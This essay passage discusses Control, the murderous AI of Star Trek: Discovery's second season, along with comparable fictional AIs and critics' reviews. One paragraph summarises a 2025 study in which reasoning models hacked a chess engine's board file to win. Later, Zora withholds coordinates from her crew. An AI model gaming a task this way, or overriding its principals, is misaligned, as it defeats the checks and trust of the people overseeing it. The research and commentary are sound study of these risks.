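Nomad, a space probe in "The Changeling", is more like Control. Its maker sent it out to look for new life, but after an accident it merged with an alien probe built to sterilise soil. It came to believe that it should find life and destroy whatever was imperfect, and it killed four billion people in one star system. Nomad and Control both combine a harmless purpose with something foreign, but *Discovery* never makes clear what each part contributed to Control, as "The Changeling" does for Nomad.

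The M-5, a computer that takes over the Enterprise for a test, is a poorer match for Control because it has no plan for the galaxy. Its inventor modelled it on his own mind, and it becomes erratic and attacks four Federation ships during a war game.

The nearest match in name and job comes from Mack's novel *Control* (March 2017), which is about Uraei, a surveillance AI that watches over the Federation. Bibliotica's *Star Trek Section 31* (2019) explains that a civilian scientist creates a threat-assessment program in the Federation's early days and sells it to the government. Much later, Julian Bashir, the doctor from *Deep Space Nine*, tries to bring down Section 31.

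Mack was thinking about the United States. In TrekMovie's *Author David Mack On How Surveillance State Inspired ‘Star Trek: Section 31: Control’*, he complained about weak oversight of the court that approves surveillance and about a vote in Congress that day against online privacy protections. He wondered what would happen if a government used predictive algorithms to analyse everything it collected and the system "started doing things its own way". TrekToday's review of the novel emphasises the same danger of an AI that can act unchecked on whatever it learns and thinks much faster than the people it is supposed to protect.

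Readers of Britt's article who know the novels, though, describe Uraei as an AI that is present in every piece of Federation technology and believes it is keeping the Federation safe. It threatens people's freedom and privacy, and some of their lives, but it has no reason to end all life because it is trying to protect the Federation.

Mack, who wrote *Control*, has personal links to the series. According to Memory Alpha's *David Mack*, he wrote the first *Discovery* tie-in novel and profiled the Shenzhou's crew for it. Those profiles are the source of the name Kamran Gant, the man whose corpse Control uses. In 2014 Mack had also pitched a *Star Trek* series to Kurtzman's company with two other novelists, one of whom, Kirsten Beyer, later got a job on *Discovery*. Somebody on the series therefore probably knew the book. But neither Mack nor the showrunners appear to have said that the season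 borrowed from it, and Bibliotica's reviewer, who read it while the last episodes were coming out, called it "not the same story".

### Could a real AI become Control?

In the StarTrek.com essay *Is Our AI on the Way to Becoming Control?*, the science writer Ramin Skibba describes Control as determined to fulfill its mission in a way its designers never intended, which is close to Den of Geek's reading. He compares the holograms of Patar to faked videos of politicians, and Airiam's infection to the risk that hackers could get into brain implants. The essay is undated, but it was written after the season ended, because it mentions a faked video of Mark Zuckerberg that appeared in June 2019.

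Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, was worried about weapons. He told Skibba that gradual automation could lead to larger swarms of drones and to AI systems that operate with little or no human involvement. A conflict could then escalate, or a system failure could do more damage. His concern, which doesn't depend on machines wanting anything, is closer to Patar's proposal to hand Starfleet's decisions to Control than to anything Control says about life.

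Mark Riedl, who directed a lab at Georgia Tech, distinguished narrow systems, which do one thing better than people, from a "broad superhuman" AI like Control, which does everything better. He said researchers had basically no idea how to build the broad kind, and he doubted they ever would.

That view was reasonable at the time, but it now looks less convincing. By December 2026, general-purpose models often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had helped solve open problems in mathematics.

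Riedl thought that HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was a more likely danger than Control. HAL kills most of its crew, which Riedl attributes to its creator giving it a wrong or imprecise goal. In the sequel, *2010*, the explanation is that HAL had conflicting instructions to report accurately to the crew and to hide the mission's purpose from them. Either way, HAL's problem concerns one mission and one ship, and HAL does not conclude that all life must end. Skibba's essay gives a more domestic example, in which a caregiver robot that has to fetch medicine as soon as possible knocks people down on the way and robs the pharmacy.

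Researchers have since seen real models do something similar on a small scale. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and colleagues (2025) told AI models to win against a strong chess program and gave them access to the computer running the game. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 often tried to hack the game instead of playing properly, for example by changing the file that recorded the pieces' positions. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

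The models were instructed to win, and a model that moves its opponent's pieces has won in a sense. This supports the idea that a machine can satisfy an instruction in a way nobody wanted, without being conscious or hating anyone, but it does not support the rest of Control's story. The models took a shortcut in a test, which does not resemble deciding that they are the only life worth protecting.

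Control also knows what people want from it. Burnham tells it directly that its makers programmed it to protect life, and it carries on anyway. A clearer instruction might have fixed the problem in the chess experiment, but it probably would not have helped Burnham.

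## How the story ended and what critics thought

Pike's plan to blow up Discovery fails in "Such Sweet Sorrow", the two-part finale released on 11 and 18 April 2019. The ship gets away from the Section 31 fleet and meets the Enterprise. The crew crosses over and starts Discovery's self-destruct sequence, but the Sphere data takes control of the ship's systems and stops the sequence. The data also protects the ship when the Enterprise fires torpedoes at it. Snowden's review of the finale collects options that viewers suggested but nobody in the episode mentions, such as firing more torpedoes, using Starfleet's code for lowering another ship's shields, or talking to the data, which was showing signs of intelligence.

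Since the crew can neither delete the archive nor destroy the ship, Burnham proposes sending Discovery into the future. She will wear a copy of her mother's suit, powered by the crystal from Boreth, and lead the ship through a wormhole to a time more than 900 years ahead. A fifth signal takes Discovery and the Enterprise to the planet Xahea, where Queen Po, a gifted engineer and friend of Tilly's, helps make the crystal usable. Pike returns to the Enterprise to hold off Control, while Saru takes command of Discovery. Georgiou and much of the crew stay aboard, knowing that they probably won't come home.

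### Control's defeat

Control arrives with its thirty ships and releases hundreds of drones. Discovery and the Enterprise send out about 200 shuttles and pods to meet them. Starfleet can't help because Control has jammed communications, but Tyler brings L'Rell and a Klingon fleet, and Saru's sister arrives with fighters built by the species that used to prey on the Kelpiens.

When Discovery lowers its shields to let Burnham out, Control beams aboard in Leland's body. Georgiou and Nhan fight it through the corridors. Georgiou tells it that the data is in the spore drive's console, traps it in the drive's chamber and magnetises the floor. The nanobots ooze out of Leland while he screams. Snowden connects this with Gant's defeat two episodes earlier. Spock used magnetism to hold nanobots that had already left their host, whereas Georgiou uses it to drag them out.

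Control lost Gant and kept operating everywhere else, but when it loses Leland, all its ships and drones stop. The episode doesn't explain why a program that can run a whole fleet should depend on one body. Jammer's Reviews' *Such Sweet Sorrow, Part 2* asks why Control still uses Leland when he no longer fools anyone, and gives the practical answer that the heroes need somebody to punch. The A.V. Club's review of the finale expresses disbelief at how easily the heroes won.

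Snowden also wonders why Control still wants the Sphere data so badly when it has already killed most of Section 31 and taken its fleet without being fully conscious. But ending all life in the galaxy is a much larger job than seizing thirty ships, and Gabrielle Burnham only saw Control manage it after it had the data.

### The signals and Pike's future

During the battle, Burnham cannot get her suit to take her forward in time. She and Spock work out that she must first go back and create the five signals that led Discovery to this point, each of which helped prepare the crew for the battle. DeCandido lists them in *The Director of Your Opponent's Fate* (2019). The first brought the engineer Jett Reno aboard, for example, and another freed the Kelpiens who now come to the rescue. Burnham makes a sixth signal to guide Discovery through the wormhole and sends a seventh from the other side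 to let Spock know she is safe.

So Burnham sent the signal that led Pike to Boreth, and neither Control nor her mother was involved. DeCandido thought the explanation fitted together well. The A.V. Club found it clever but unsatisfying, because the signals exist mainly so that they can exist. Jammer's Reviews suspects that the writers changed the signals' purpose when the showrunners changed mid-season, which would explain some of the inconsistencies.

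Pike's bargain also comes up again. An unexploded torpedo lodges in the Enterprise's hull, and somebody has to close a blast door from the side where the explosion will be. Pike argues that the torpedo can't go off while he is there, because he has seen a different future for himself. Cornwell asks how many people will suffer if he is wrong. She sends him away, closes the door and dies in the explosion.

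Burnham had also seen a future in the crystal, in which Leland stepped out of a lift and started shooting. This happens almost exactly as she saw it, but the crew forces him to retreat. Spock tells her that the crystal showed only one possible future. Snowden reasonably asks why that wouldn't also apply to Pike. Spock's point certainly applies to Control, which had assured Burnham that every future ended the same way.

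### Did Discovery need to leave?

After the nanobots leave Leland's body, Georgiou reports to the bridge that he is dead and Control is "neutralized". Discovery still follows Burnham into the wormhole. The most common objection to the finale is that the journey's only purpose was to keep the data from Control, and DeCandido asks why the crew still needed to go once Control was dead. He thought a line about another copy surviving somewhere would have been enough. Screen Rant opened its discussion of the finale's loose ends with the same question.

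DeCandido's readers offered several answers. One pointed out that the crew couldn't be sure Control was gone, because destroying the nanobots in Gant had not destroyed it. This is a good argument, and the failed purge in the tenth episode strengthens it. Another reader thought somebody else might misuse the archive. The A.V. Club considered that possibility too, but found it odd for a franchise about exploration to suggest that some knowledge is too dangerous to keep.

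A third answer, predestination, holds that the crew had to go because the signals showed that it had gone. This works less well, because Burnham has already made the five signals that brought everyone to the battle by the time Georgiou defeats Control. Only the last two depend on the journey, and the sixth, which guides the ship, would not be needed if the ship stayed home.

Alex Kurtzman's comments did not make the plot more convincing either. In an interview with The Hollywood Reporter, excerpted in TrekCore's *Alex Kurtzman on STAR TREK*, he confirmed that Control was "officially neutralized", so the crew's caution was unnecessary, though they couldn't have known it. His own reason for the jump was creative freedom. He had worked on the *Star Trek* films directed by J.J. Abrams, where it was hard to put Captain Kirk in danger because the audience knew how Kirk would die. Those films got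 around the problem with an alternate timeline, and *Discovery* did so by moving to the far future, where no established events limited the story. Jammer's Reviews had guessed as much, calling the in-story explanation reverse-engineered.

In the last scenes, set in the time Discovery has left, Pike, Spock and the others tell Starfleet that the ship was destroyed. On Spock's recommendation, Starfleet makes it treason for them to mention the ship, its crew or the spore drive again, so that nothing like Control can recur. It also puts Tyler in charge of Section 31 and promises that the agency will be more open. The secrecy explains why nobody in the older series, which are set later, mentions Burnham or the spore drive.

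DeCandido disliked this ending far more than the journey. Spock never mentioned his parents or his fiancée in the original series until he had to, so his silence about a foster sister needed no explanation. Jammer's Reviews called the order of silence "kind of lame, but mostly acceptable". Gavia Baker-Whitelaw of the Daily Dot was delighted because it ended two years of arguments about whether the series fitted with the others.

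### Zora and the Sphere data

The Sphere data travels to the future in Discovery's computer and eventually becomes a member of the crew. Viewers had met this character before the second season began, in the short film "Calypso" (2018). In it, a soldier named Craft wakes up aboard an empty Discovery, and the ship's computer, Zora, tells him that the crew left her there a thousand years ago. After the finale, Screen Rant asked when the ship had become sentient. Over the third and fourth seasons, the Sphere data merges with the computer, which develops emotions and takes the name Zora.

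The crew has to decide whether to trust Zora in "...But to Connect", a fourth-season episode from December 2021. An anomaly is destroying worlds, and Zora has worked out where its makers live. She refuses to give the crew the coordinates because she is afraid they will die there. Paul Stamets, the scientist who operates the spore drive, remembers Control and does not want to live inside a machine that can overrule its officers. His worry is fair, because Control also began by withholding information from the people it served, and Zora's wish to protect the crew does little to make her secrecy more reassuring.

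Zora offers Stamets a way to shut her down, and her willingness persuades him that he can trust her without it. Kovich, a Federation official sent to assess her, recognises her as a new form of life. She joins Starfleet, which places her under the captain's orders, and hands over the coordinates. Control had killed the admirals who could overrule it, so the two machines differ less in intelligence than in whether they accept a check on their power. Zora also makes it harder to blame the Sphere data for Control's plans, because the same archive helped her become conscious and she grew attached to her crew.

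*Discovery* returned to "Calypso" in its last episode, "Life, Itself" (2024), in which an older Burnham takes the ship into deep space and leaves Zora to wait for Craft. In *Discovery Showrunner Explains How the Finale's Surprising Twists Fit Trek Canon*, Britt counts this as one of the episode's two major solutions because it resolved a mystery that had been open since 2018.

### Another Control

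Bo Yeon Kim and Erika Lippoldt, who wrote "Through the Valley of Shadows", share the story credit for *Star Trek: Section 31*, a television film that Paramount+ released on 24 January 2025. They began developing it as a series about Georgiou while working on *Discovery*'s second season. After years of delays it became a film, with a screenplay by Craig Sweeny. Many critics disliked it, and several thought it was the worst *Star Trek* production so far.

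The film takes place several decades after Control's defeat, when Section 31's director is also called Control. Jamie Lee Curtis appears briefly at the end as the director, who has cybernetic implants and gives Georgiou's team its next mission. The plot doesn't connect her with the AI that killed the agency's earlier leaders. The original Control has hardly come up in the debate about real AI in 2025 and 2026.

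### Reviews of the episode

"Through the Valley of Shadows" has a score of 78 percent on Rotten Tomatoes, meaning that seven of its nine reviews were positive. With so few reviews, one critic's change of mind would move the score by 11 points. Zack Handlen of The A.V. Club gave the episode a B+, Devon Maloney of Vulture gave it three stars out of five, and Jammer's Reviews gave it two out of four. Sopan Deb of The New York Times complained of a plot hole that was "too much for me to bear".

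Most reviewers preferred Pike's half of the episode. DeCandido's Tor.com review of 5 April 2019 called it an example of how to write a prequel. He liked that it explains Pike's yes-or-no beeps in "The Menagerie". The new scene shows the injured Pike in constant agony, and DeCandido suggests that yes and no may be the most he can manage. TrekNews called the scene probably Pike's defining moment, but wanted him to struggle longer over the decision. Jammer's Reviews thought the vision was the most substantial part of the episode, despite finding the rule behind it arbitrary.

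Several critics gave much of the credit to Anson Mount, who plays Pike. Handlen thought the choice made little sense but worked because Mount conveyed Pike's fear and uncertainty so well. But he doubted anyone cared about the story of L'Rell and Tyler's lost child.

James Whitbrook of io9, whose review Gizmodo Australia also published, had the opposite preference. He admired the tragedy of Pike's decision but thought it was a bleak fate for the most hopeful character in the series, and that the writers had chosen it mainly for the pleasure of showing the famous wheelchair again. He also noticed that the episode's two halves contradict each other, since Burnham learns that she can still change a future that seemed settled while Pike learns that he can't change his.

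Whitbrook is right that the episode doesn't explain why fate should bind Pike but not Burnham, and the finale makes the rule more confusing. This is the most interesting criticism of the episode, though the contrast between the two isn't entirely a mistake. Pike accepts his future to save other people, and the crystal he brings back lets Burnham carry out her plan.

Opinions of the Control plot varied more. Handlen enjoyed it as a tight piece of suspense with a predictable but creepy twist, and wished the episode had spent longer building it up. He still called the hour "piece-moving", meaning that it mainly got everyone into position for the finale. DeCandido agreed that the ship plot mostly moved things along, but he was glad to see Burnham and Spock simply working together after so much family pain. Whitbrook wrote that their relationship had become one of the series' highlights as the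 season went on. He was also interested in Gant as an officer whom the war had driven to Section 31, and would have preferred more of that to another person taken over by an evil AI.

Jammer's Reviews found the same plot competent but unremarkable and felt that the season was stalling. Den of Geek's review was harsher. It called the nanobot fight "pretty stupid" and argued that the characters in both halves of the episode acted only because the plot required it. It also objected to bringing back Gant, arguing that a character viewers need a flashback to remember is probably not worth the trouble. The objection has some merit, but Control needed a face that Burnham trusted, whether or not viewers trusted it too.

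In *Netflix TV review*, Winterton (2019) gave Pike's story ten, Burnham's nine and the cliffhanger ten. In a smaller subplot, Reno, whose wife died in the Klingon war, urges the ship's doctor, Hugh Culber, to go back to Stamets while he can. DeCandido liked the scene, but Handlen found the romance frustrating because the writers had told viewers so little about either man.

### The season and afterwards

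Critics generally thought the second season was better than the first. They liked its lighter tone, its cast and its expensive look, but disagreed about its efforts to fit with older *Star Trek*. The A.V. Club, which gave the finale another B+, found the season more cohesive than the first, with a clearer purpose. Jammer's Reviews also found it more cohesive, but weaker as a whole than its individual parts, and gave the finale three stars for its showmanship. Gizmodo's review criticized the finale as incoherent but praised Burnham and Spock's farewell for giving the battle the emotion it had lacked. Snowden was the least impressed, calling the season "mediocre at best" before the finale and the ending unsatisfying after it.

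The episode's reputation is much like the season's. Reviewers liked the performances and the spectacle but found the reasons for what happened less convincing. This weakness hurt Control most, because it appeared only in borrowed bodies and had no actor of its own to make up for its thin motive.

Pike was better received, and viewers petitioned for a series about him. TrekToday's *Kurtzman* quotes Kurtzman telling The Hollywood Reporter that "the fans have been heard". CBS All Access ordered *Strange New Worlds* in May 2020, and Pike's knowledge of his accident became part of that series. In 2022 Alasdair Stuart published *Gold Archive 2*, a 107-page book about "Through the Valley of Shadows". According to the publisher's description, which doesn't mention Control, the book argues that Pike is the character who holds *Star Trek* together and discusses what the time crystals reveal about the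 franchise.
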